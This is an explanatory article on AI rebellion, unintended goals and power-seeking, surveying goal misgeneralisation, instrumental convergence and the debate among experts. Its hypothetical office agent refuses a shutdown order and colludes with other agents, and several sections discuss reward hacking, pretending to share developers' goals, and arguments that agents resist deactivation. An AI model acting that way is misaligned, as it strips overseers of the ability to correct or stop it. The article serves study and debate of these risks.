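# Whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own, and whether to prepare for an AI rebellion

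## What an AI rebellion would be, and what it would not

An AI rebellion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems knowingly reject human authority and act together against it for aims of their own. Writers imagined one before electronic computers existed. It has become a practical question because companies now run AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or a code runner to take many steps towards a task with little human direction. Some people think more capable agents will form goals their designers never intended and act against the people in charge. Others think agents simply do the tasks people give them, or that the larger dangers come from the people who own and use them.

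Much of this disagreement depends on what "goal" and "rebellion" mean, and on how current AI models come to act.

### How a model comes to have goals

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but current AI models learn from examples, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped prepare, explains. A model is a very large network of simple computing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine what the model produces.

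Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers train a language model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The model predicts how a passage continues, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights to make the next prediction slightly better. This goes on for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

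In post-training, developers give the model tasks and score the results. Sometimes the score comes from human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer directly. Developers call the score a "reward", but it is only a number that the algorithm uses to change the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. To make an agent, developers then connect the finished model to tools, a memory and software that lets it plan.

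Developers choose the training text and the scoring method, and training produces whatever weights happen to score well. No one writes a goal into those weights, which is why people in the field often describe models as grown rather than built. A manager can type "keep costs low" into an agent's instructions, but how the agent acts on that instruction depends on its training.

A goal here is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, even when circumstances change. Suppose an agent tries to book a train to Leeds, finds the line closed and books a coach instead. The goal was to get the traveller to Leeds, and the train was a means. Saying that a system has a goal implies nothing about whether it has feelings or is conscious.

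An AI system is misaligned when it acts on goals other than those its developers or users intended. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, whatever its motive. People often discuss the two together, but either can occur alone. A misaligned agent may be easy to switch off, while an agent with the intended goal could repeat a mistake across thousands of computers faster than anyone can react.

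### Four meanings of "goals beyond human frameworks"

People who expect trouble sometimes say that advanced AI will have goals beyond human frameworks. The phrase can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

- **Goals nobody intended.** These can be quite mundane. If developers reward a model for answers that examiners like, its behaviour may come to steer towards pleasing examiners and not towards being right.
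- **Goals too alien for people to recognise.** The outcome that the system steers towards matches no human concept, so an observer could watch it for months without being able to say what it was after.
- **Conclusions the system reasons its way to.** It starts from values people gave it and follows them somewhere they did not expect. An agent with instructions to reduce suffering might conclude that livestock farming should end.
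- **Interests of its own that it defends.** The system acts to stay in operation, to keep its weights unchanged or to hold on to resources, and it resists when people threaten these.

Only the last meaning necessarily involves opposition to people. An unintended goal may be harmless, and the agent whose reasoning leads it to an unwelcome view of farming may only write a memo about it. The claim about alien goals is the hardest to test, because strange behaviour caused by an unrecognisable goal would look much like a mistake from outside.

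### Four marks of a rebellion

A literal rebellion, as opposed to a malfunction or a refusal, needs all of these:

1. **An aim that nobody assigned.** The system steers towards something that neither its developers nor its users asked for.
2. **Awareness of an authority.** Its behaviour depends on some representation of who is entitled to direct it or stop it.
3. **Rejection of that authority.** It sets aside an instruction that it has understood. Misreading the instruction does not count.
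4. **Joint action against the authority.** Several systems, or several copies of one system, work together.

This is a demanding test, and some researchers use the word "rebellion" much more loosely. In *The AI Rebellion*, Aha and Coman (2017) define "rebel agents" as AI agents that can object to or reject the goals other agents assign to them, or challenge how those others behave. They count reluctance, protest and refusal as rebellion, think much of it desirable, and contrast it with the "robot uprising" of popular stories. One of their examples is a hand-held tool that refuses to carry out a movement that violates the task specification. The tool can resist its user's hand, but its designers gave it the aim of doing the job correctly, so it lacks the first mark.

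Refusal has its own risks. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) discusses how an agent could justify its non-compliance with alternative accounts of events, either sincerely or deceptively. An agent that refuses and then misleads people about why is much closer to rebellion than the tool is.

Whether disobedience counts as rebellion also depends on whose authority the agent rejects. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that an AI system may disobey its user while doing what its developers built it to do.

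People blur this distinction in ordinary usage. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) presented participants with a scenario in which an AI rejects the instructions of the human it is dealing with and instead passes information to a superior, in what looks like a military hierarchy. Participants most often described this as unauthorised action, because the AI had not asked for consent or had gone beyond the request. One called it "pretty much rebellion". It does not meet all four marks of a rebellion, since the AI overrode one person in favour of someone higher up and acted alone.

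### One office agent, told to cut costs

Suppose that a firm gives an AI agent the task of cutting the costs of its head office.

The most likely bad result is that the agent takes its task too far. It cancels the cleaners, the lift inspections and a software licence that the accounts department needs. Costs fall, but the office stops working. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task, or the measure of success, while defeating its purpose. The agent might even cancel the service that managers use to review its work, purely because the service is expensive. That would be alarming, but the agent is still pursuing the goal the firm assigned, and it stops when the finance director tells it to.

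In a rebellion, the agent pursues a goal the firm never gave it, such as staying in service permanently. In its working notes, it identifies the finance director as the person who can retire it. When she orders it to shut down, it understands the order and refuses, and the agents that run payroll and purchasing help it stop her from enforcing the order. This case has all four marks. Without the other agents, it would involve only one disobedient system, which may be dangerous but is a different problem. Agents can also work together, the fourth mark, without the other three being present. Many AI agents worked together in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that attack does not settle the matter by itself.

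A takeover means that AI systems gain lasting power over human affairs against human wishes, which can happen without open conflict. In this case, the agents would quietly pursue an aim of their own without ever refusing anything. They would arrange contracts and approvals so that every important decision went through them. An observer might not be able to identify when a rebellion began, and by the time the directors objected, there would be no practical way to undo the arrangement.

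Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as institutions come to rely on AI, does not require a hidden aim. For example, an agent does its job well, so a firm puts it in charge of the budget and later of hiring. Competitors do the same, and going back would ruin the firm. Ten years later, the managers who understood the accounts have retired, and the directors sign what the agents give them. People have lost control of the firm, although none of the four marks is present.

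Experts who fear the loss of human control differ over which of these they expect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys experts' public statements and identifies one group that expects superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outperforms people in every field, to escape human control. Predictions within that group range from a single system that cooperates at first and then suddenly seizes power, to a slow handover as AI replaces people in economic, political and social roles. Someone who expects the slow handover can therefore expect AI to cause human extinction without expecting a rebellion.

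### The image in fiction and early computing

Both routes are old ideas. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed most of its machines after a scholar argued that they were evolving far faster than living things and would supplant humanity. People fuel, repair and improve Butler's machines because they profit from it, and eventually cannot live without them, though the machines never fight anyone.

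Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) depicts an open revolt that has all four marks of a rebellion. The play introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its robots are artificial workers made of something closer to flesh than to metal. A scientist at the factory alters some of them, and they come to resent their masters, organise, and kill every human being but one.

The early computer scientists mostly went back to the other story. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human abilities before long and, citing *Erewhon*, said that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried about obedience. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he compared learning machines to the magic in folk tales that grants a wish to the letter. He warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine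 once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Such a machine would be like the over-zealous office agent, except that the finance director could not stop it.

### What people disagree about

Čapek's version has dominated films, but it is a small part of the serious argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to measure this using transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme that has hosted many prominent people in AI. They used language models to break each guest's opinions into chains of reasoning, each consisting of a conclusion and the premises that support it. The models sorted the premises by type: present fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or moral judgement. They also filled in premises that the argument needed but the speaker had left unsaid.

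Two language models coded the transcripts independently, and a third combined their work. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the root of each disagreement, the earliest point where the two chains conflict. Their first version, from December 2025, covered 463 transcripts. In a September 2026 revision, they added later episodes and found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

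The revision also grouped similar arguments. The counts below are of chains of reasoning on the pessimistic side, which come to 115 in all.

| Argument | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI with misaligned goals eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 |
| Self-improving AI escapes human control | 10 | 10 |
| A few organisations or states use AI for authoritarian control | 7 | 7 |
| Alien AI minds evade human understanding | 5 | 4 |
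| A hostile AI uprising destroys humanity | 4 | 4 |

An uprising accounts for about 3% of the pessimistic chains and alien minds for about 4%, which suggests that the pessimists on the podcast rarely rely on the uprising story. The public may still have learned to be afraid from a century of robot fiction, as two guests on the optimistic side argued.

The sample is limited to guests of one programme, about 88% of them men in the first version, and how often people make an argument doesn't show whether it is correct. The coding seems decent, since two doctoral students checked 200 of the later chains and accepted 196 without reservation. But some results changed a lot between versions. Moral disagreement was the root of about 1% of the disputes over existential risk in the first version and about 11% in the revision, which is too large a change to treat either number as firm.

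In both versions, though, claims about cause and effect were the most common root, at 37% and then 40%. When Truong and colleagues examined those causal disputes in the first version, they kept finding a split between speakers who regard AI as an artefact whose behaviour people can design and speakers who regard it as something that emerges from a process nobody fully understands. Training raises the same question of how far choosing the data and the scoring amounts to choosing the goals.

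Four views come out of this debate:

- **Unintended goals will lead AI systems to seek power over people.** The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds a strong form of this view and thinks that controlling superintelligent AI is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, also expects it to end in human extinction.
- **AI systems could reject human authority for reasons of their own.** This is the nearest to a literal rebellion and has fewer defenders. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib take seriously the possibility of conflict between people and AI systems that have interests to protect.
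- **AI agents obey and do not rebel.** Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, argues that intelligence brings no desire to dominate and that engineers can design AI systems to be controllable.
- **Misuse, concentrated power and gradual dependence matter more.** The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna consider talk of extinction a distraction from harms that people are already doing with AI. Others who hold this view, such as the computer scientist David Duvenaud, are very worried about the long run, and expect people to lose their influence without any AI system having to take it from them.

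## The argument that training produces goals nobody chose

People who expect AI systems to seek power over humanity usually claim that training gives AI systems goals nobody chose, and that almost any such goal gives a capable system reasons to gain power. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, since an unintended goal may be harmless.

The best-known recent statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their conclusion that if anyone builds superhuman AI, the default outcome is that people lose control of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made parts of the argument earlier.

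### Intelligence does not settle what a system aims at

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence, he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. The thesis contradicts many people's first response, which is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see that a silly goal is silly.

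Given that definition, the thesis is hard to deny. A planner that can work out which actions lead to which results can rank the results by lives saved, paperclips made or grains of sand counted on a beach. Its ability to plan doesn't determine which ranking it uses. Bostrom thinks people resist this because every highly intelligent being they have met is human. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

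He also considers the view that some goals are irrational or immoral, and that a rational being would see this. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a system might plan very well without grasping them.

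Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal, and a system whose goal is to become stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis concerns what is possible, though people on both sides often read more into it. It gives no probability that a real AI system will have a bizarre goal. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) notes that people's ability to build something is no reason to expect that they will. The thesis also doesn't imply that goals are unpredictable. Bostrom says that a system's behaviour becomes easier to predict if its designers can reliably engineer its goals.

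*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the claim about possibility. The strong version holds that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, while the weak version holds that almost any pairing is possible in at least one environment. The difference matters because real environments favour some goals over others. For example, a company would soon withdraw a model that openly spent its time counting sand.

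*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so an organism's intelligence comes with values already built in. That is a fair point about how minds arise in practice, but it doesn't refute a thesis about what is possible. And even if the process that produces an intelligence also determines its values, AI training may produce values other than the ones the developers had in mind.

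### When developers reward the wrong thing

Developers can give an AI system an unintended goal by specifying its objective badly. Norbert Wiener warned of this mistake when he wrote about machines that grant wishes to the letter, and Russell made it central to *Human Compatible* (2019). He compares developers to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

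Russell's explanation is partly mathematical. If an objective depends on only some of the things people care about, a system that optimises it will often push the rest to extreme values, because the objective doesn't constrain them. For example, the office agent that cancelled the lift inspections had an objective that counted costs but not safety, so it could cut spending on safety to zero.

Rewards from human judges can fail in a less obvious way. In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a judge who asks a model whether relations between men and women were bad before agriculture. The judge has already argued in print that they were. Suppose he is wrong, and the model tells him so, with good evidence. He feels defensive and marks the answer as bad. On its next try, the model agrees with him and gets a good mark.

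Two rules would explain most of the marks the model has received. One is to answer honestly and accurately, and the other is to give whatever answer the judge will believe. They produce the same answers except when the judge is wrong, and then the second rule scores better. If he is right about 95 questions in 100, a model following the first rule gets 95 good marks and one following the second gets 100. Over time, training therefore favours a rule that includes deceiving the judge, even though he wanted the truth.

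To keep the argument simple, Karnofsky assumes that developers take no specific countermeasures. More careful judges would narrow the five-mark gap, but they would struggle to close it on questions that no human can answer, which include some of the questions people most want superhuman AI to work on.

### When the reward is right and the system learns something else

A perfect reward would not remove the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard demonstration, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It scores 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A computer generated a wide variety of levels, so memorising a few routes would not have worked. But in every training level, the coin was at the far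 right end, next to a wall.

After the agent became good at the game, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and got over the obstacles, but it generally went past the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The scoring had been correct, but it could not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right" because in training both led to the same place.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training examples but differs from the intended goal in new situations. It is distinct from specification gaming, in which a system does well on a flawed measure, because the CoinRun agent did badly on a sound one.

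"Run to the wall" would also have fitted the training levels, so the researchers tried an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right and passed through all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the system also had a critic, a part that estimates how much reward is coming, and the critic's estimates peaked just before the wall. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so talking about "the" goal is a simplification even for a system this small.

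Chance can also make the behaviour look better than it is. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

How can anyone tell that a system has the wrong goal and isn't simply broken? Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path it takes. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a device following fixed habits. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the score is low and

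P(path | agent pursuing some reward) > P(path | device with fixed habits).

In a small grid world, researchers calculated a 0.9999 probability that a system was an agent if it walked reliably to the goal's old location. The probability was 0.07 for a system that had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers usually have to judge by eye whether a system is an agent.

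In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found the same pattern in other kinds of system, including a language model that had learned its task from ten examples in its prompt.

| Intended task | What the examples had in common | What changed | What the system did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in random places | Went to the top right corner | Langosco and colleagues |
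| Find a yellow line in a maze | The target was both yellow and a line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time | Langosco and colleagues |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests | Langosco and colleagues |
| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A partner that often showed the right order | A partner that took a wrong order | Followed the partner | Shah and colleagues |
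| Work out sums containing unknown letters | Two unknowns in each sum | No unknowns: 6 + 2 | Asked "What's 6?" | Shah and colleagues |

In the chest game, keys were useful only for opening chests, but the agent collected far more than it could use. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many it was carrying. In the sphere game, the agent still followed its partner even though its input included the penalties it was receiving, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

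More varied training can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues also eliminated the problem in CoinRun by varying the training. They admit that they designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens by accident.

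In real products it can be hard to tell which of the two mistakes has occurred. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice to someone who asked how to steal from a grocery shop. It may have learned to be informative from innocent questions and then done the same with a harmful one, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its human judges to put helpfulness first, so the judges may have rewarded answers like this. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

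### The comparison with evolution

An agent that runs past a coin poses little danger, but Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue that a much more capable system could end up with goals that look bizarre to people.

Natural selection favours genes whose carriers leave more descendants, so descendants are the equivalent of reward in training. Yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. They like sweet food and sex, which used to go along with surviving and having children. People later became capable enough to get what they liked without the effects that selection had favoured, by inventing contraception and sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who watched early humans eating fruit would probably not have predicted either invention.

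Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that enjoying sugary and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, until new technology turned a small mismatch between what people enjoy and what is healthy into a big one. He summed up the lesson as "You don't get what you train for", the title of the book's chapter on the subject.

Langosco and colleagues, who draw the same comparison, suggest that training might settle on a substitute because substitutes can be simpler to learn and often come up more frequently than the thing they stand for. A person has children a few times in a lifetime at most but gets hungry several times a day.

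Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that developers train a model to be helpful, and its behaviour comes to steer towards something that went along with helpfulness in training, such as a certain kind of grateful reply. While the model is weak, it can get those replies only by helping people. A far more capable system might find a better source, its equivalent of sucralose. That source might not involve people at all, and the system's goal would then look pointless to us.

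Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what the substitute would be. They think engineers won't know either, because gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights, finds a mostly working answer by trial and error, and engineers don't choose that answer for a purpose (*Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the book's website).

### Whether training resembles evolution

Many critics think the comparison with natural selection is poor. Quintin Pope made an influential version of this objection in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argued that natural selection had no way to make our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. Language models encounter human values throughout their training, so the training algorithm could make them care about those values directly.

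Developers also choose the training data, reward particular actions, look at the results and train again. Natural selection shaped people's inborn likes and dislikes but did not control what each person then learned from life. Some critics prefer to compare training to selective breeding, in which breeders check the animals in every generation and can deliberately select for friendliness.

*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* objects more broadly that the book offers parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence.

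People who defend the comparison with evolution don't usually claim that it is exact. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* argues that it correctly predicts several ordinary facts about machine learning, such as that models can fit their training data too closely, much as a species can adapt to one niche and do badly outside it. It concludes that the comparison deserves some weight on questions where people are very uncertain. A commenter on *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* replied to Pope that children pick up values from the people around them because they already have a strategy for doing so, and that an AI system could be exposed to the same values without having that strategy. Even people who like the comparison with selective breeding accept that it might fail with animals much cleverer than the breeders, though they think this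 would happen only far above current human abilities.

The critics are right that developers have much more control than natural selection had. But the case for unintended goals doesn't depend on evolution, because the same mechanism appeared in CoinRun, where the AI system's developers chose both the levels and the reward. The comparison with evolution adds the claim that the mismatch between intended and learned goals will become enormous, and the differences between training and evolution matter most for that claim.

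### Whether models can learn human values from text

Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. If just one is left out, such as our dislike of boredom, the ideal future according to the rest might be a single perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face with no nose looks badly wrong. Yet AI systems that learned from photographs produce convincing faces and almost never leave out the nose. A philosopher writing down human values from memory might omit boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might omit the nose, but systems that learn from large amounts of data tend not to make that kind of mistake. Grace thinks that if AI learned her values as well as it has learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

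Language models know a great deal about what people care about, which is a strong answer to the old worry that nobody could write a complete list of human values.

The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from pursuing it. A con artist may understand his victims' hopes very well without wanting to fulfil them. The orthogonality thesis supports this reply, since it implies that a system can have an excellent model of human values and still steer towards something else. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on text makes such a system likely or merely possible, because the thesis doesn't cover likelihood.

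The comparison with faces also leaves out the effect of searching for the best option. A face generator produces typical faces, like those it learned from, but a powerful agent with a goal would search for whatever satisfies the goal best, which may be far from typical. For example, when researchers tune an image to make an image classifier as confident as possible, the result can look like meaningless patterns to a person. So Grace's argument is more reassuring about systems that imitate good human behaviour than about systems that search hard for the highest score.

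### How close is close enough

Grace also questions whether an AI system's values need to match ours exactly. People already disagree, and one person might reach different values depending on how they happened to think things over. Human values therefore span a range, and having an AI system with values in that range in charge would be no worse, on average, than having other people in charge.

Grace calls the distance between the values developers train for and those the system learns *d*. A catastrophe requires *d* to be larger than people could tolerate. Nobody knows how large *d* will be or how much people could tolerate, but Grace expects *d* to shrink as the amount of training data grows. She says she can't think of a concrete goal that is close enough to human values to survive a lot of training but would still be an absolute disaster. She adds that only a system with long-term goals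 has much reason to reshape the world. For example, a player who mainly wants to win the timed chess game she is playing shouldn't spend her time gathering resources.

Grace makes one important exception: training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to act on its own. Its behaviour in training would look perfect whatever the size of *d*. Shah and colleagues describe the same possibility, in which two very knowledgeable systems, one with the intended goal and one pretending to have it, could behave identically throughout training, so the developers couldn't tell from the scores which one they had.

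Soares's point about food is a reply to the rest of her argument, because it implies that *d* can change. Liking sweetness was close to liking nourishment when people ate fruit, but the two grew further apart once factories made sweet food. If AI goals change in the same way, a small *d* in testing is weak evidence that *d* will stay small once a system has many more options.

The argument depends mostly on that step from a small mismatch in training to a huge one later. Bostrom's thesis establishes only that strange goals are possible, and the experiments show that training sometimes produces unintended ones. Neither shows that the goals of very capable systems will be far from human values. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is the default, so their argument requires goals that far from human values to be the normal result.

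Moving the coin in a few levels fixed the problem in CoinRun, but this was easy because the researchers knew that the coin's position mattered. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic and kept booking restaurants when she wanted video calls. Pessimists worry that developers can't safely vary whether the system is really in a position to take control from them, so it never is during training. Its behaviour in that position would be a guess based on other situations.

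Optimists can answer that a language model's training is far more varied than a game in which the coin never moves, and that a model which behaves well across millions of situations has probably learned something close to what its developers meant. Shah and colleagues say that learning systems are typically more likely to learn some goals than others that fit the data equally well, but that nobody yet understands these tendencies well enough to predict which goal a system will learn.

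Hanson, an economist who reviewed the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), says its core claim is that training tells you little about what a mind will want outside the training context. An exchange beneath the review on his blog, Overcoming Bias, shows that the argument depends on how little training tells you. If people could predict the broad features of an AI system's values, they could build systems with broad features they liked, so Yudkowsky and Soares need AI values to be unpredictable even in outline. The game experiments don't show that, and the evolutionary comparison is too loose to establish it, so their confidence goes well beyond the evidence they offer. But good behaviour in training would also be much weaker evidence for the optimists if a system were only pretending to share its developers' goals.

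## The argument that unintended goals lead AI systems to seek power over people

An unintended goal may be as harmless as the CoinRun agent's, so pessimists also need to show that very different goals give a capable system reasons to take the same intermediate steps, including gaining power. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence.

### Why a harmless goal could lead to conflict

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", whatever people had built them to do. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and listed five things that would help with almost any final goal: staying in operation, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

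A system whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible has a reason to stay on, because it calculates nothing once someone switches it off. As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The system would also produce fewer digits of π if its engineers changed its goal to calculating another number, so it has a reason to stop them. It has a reason to seek a better algorithm and faster chips, which would speed up the work, and money to pay for the chips.

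People might switch this system off, and they use land, energy and materials that could go into more computers. Bostrom concludes that the system would often have a reason to gather unlimited resources and remove possible threats. It would have nothing against people, just as a builder who drains a pond to put up houses has nothing against the frogs.

The argument doesn't assume that the system is conscious, hates people or wants freedom. The off switch matters only because the system produces no digits when it is off. If switching itself off produced more digits, the same reasoning would lead it to do so. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also hold that an AI catastrophe would require neither consciousness nor hostility. But they say it doesn't follow that every capable AI system must seek power or resist people who intervene.

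### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the idea mathematically. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between situations, called states, by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, its reward, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They kept the states and the possible moves between them fixed, and asked what optimal policies do under most reward functions.

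A small case shows how the result arises. An agent can stop for good at outcome A, or it can move to a hub and go on from there to B, C or D. Draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution, and suppose that there are no ties and that moving costs nothing. Moving to the hub is best whenever B, C or D has the highest value. Each outcome has the same chance of having the highest value, so

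P(moving is best) = 3/4.

With n outcomes beyond the hub, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is about 91% for ten outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine. If A represents being shut down, nearly every agent with randomly drawn values would do better by avoiding it.

The result assumes that the agent is as likely to value A most as any other outcome. Suppose instead that developers have trained the agent to value A most, and that this works 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the values are random as before. The probability that moving is best then falls to 10% of 3/4, or 7.5%. Even with ninety-nine outcomes beyond the hub, it is only 9.9%.

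The probability also depends on smaller assumptions. It falls to 1/2 if B, C and D always have the same value, because having three of them is then no better than having one. It also falls to about 1/2 if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and moving subtracts 0.25 from the value gained.

Turner and colleagues have a more general version that does not need a random draw. If the four outcomes are given the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 possible assignments. Stopping is best in only the six where A gets the 4, so moving is best in the other 18. Whenever stopping is best, swapping the values of A and B makes moving best. The researchers prove that the same kind of swap works in much larger environments if the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. "Most reward functions" therefore means most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, with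 each way counted once. In a footnote, they acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can't affect. E means the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front turns the total future reward into roughly an average per step. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2 and the hub has a power of 3/4.

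The researchers apply this to shutdown using the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a permanent "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future therefore avoids being caught, even though most of those functions look nothing like Pac-Man's real score.

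Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. But they acknowledge that their model differs greatly from real systems. Their proofs cover optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Developers also try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random, although the researchers suspect it may be hard to find ones that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

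The word "power" can also be misleading. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a robot crossing a room tends to leave a vase intact, because breaking it would permanently reduce the number of things that could happen later. This counts as seeking power in the mathematical sense, but most people would call it being careful. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that gains power in their sense takes power away from others. They only conjecture that agents which give enough weight to the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

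### What randomly chosen goals favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a weaker conclusion from a similar starting point. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from the set of all possible desires. Each set of desires assigns a number to every way the whole world might turn out. He asks whether Sia, given n possible actions, has a greater than 1/n chance of choosing a particular one.

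He found that Sia would tend to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires and give her more choices later. He found no similar tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. In a particular decision, the action that gives her more choices later can also bring her one of these, but it doesn't have to, as the vase example shows.

This is consistent with the Pac-Man result because the two treat shutdown differently. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a single final state with a single value. Sia's desires concern the whole world, which carries on after she is shut down and can still turn out in many ways, so the choice is no longer between one outcome and thousands.

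In a more ordinary example from Gallow, Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would make that person wait longer. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The milk example shows why, since acquiring more computing power might improve Sia's chances compared with doing nothing but still be worse than going to the shop.

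Defenders of Bostrom can reply that money and computing power are useful because an agent can later turn them into many other things. Gallow's simplest decisions leave this out, since each is a single choice with fixed results. A milk errand also ends within the hour, whereas a company might want an agent to manage its investments for decades.

Preserving goals is the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's results clearly support, and other philosophers reject even that. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. This seems right about what counts as irrational, but it may not be very reassuring, because an agent that sees engineers coming to change its goal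 still has that goal when it decides whether to let them change it.

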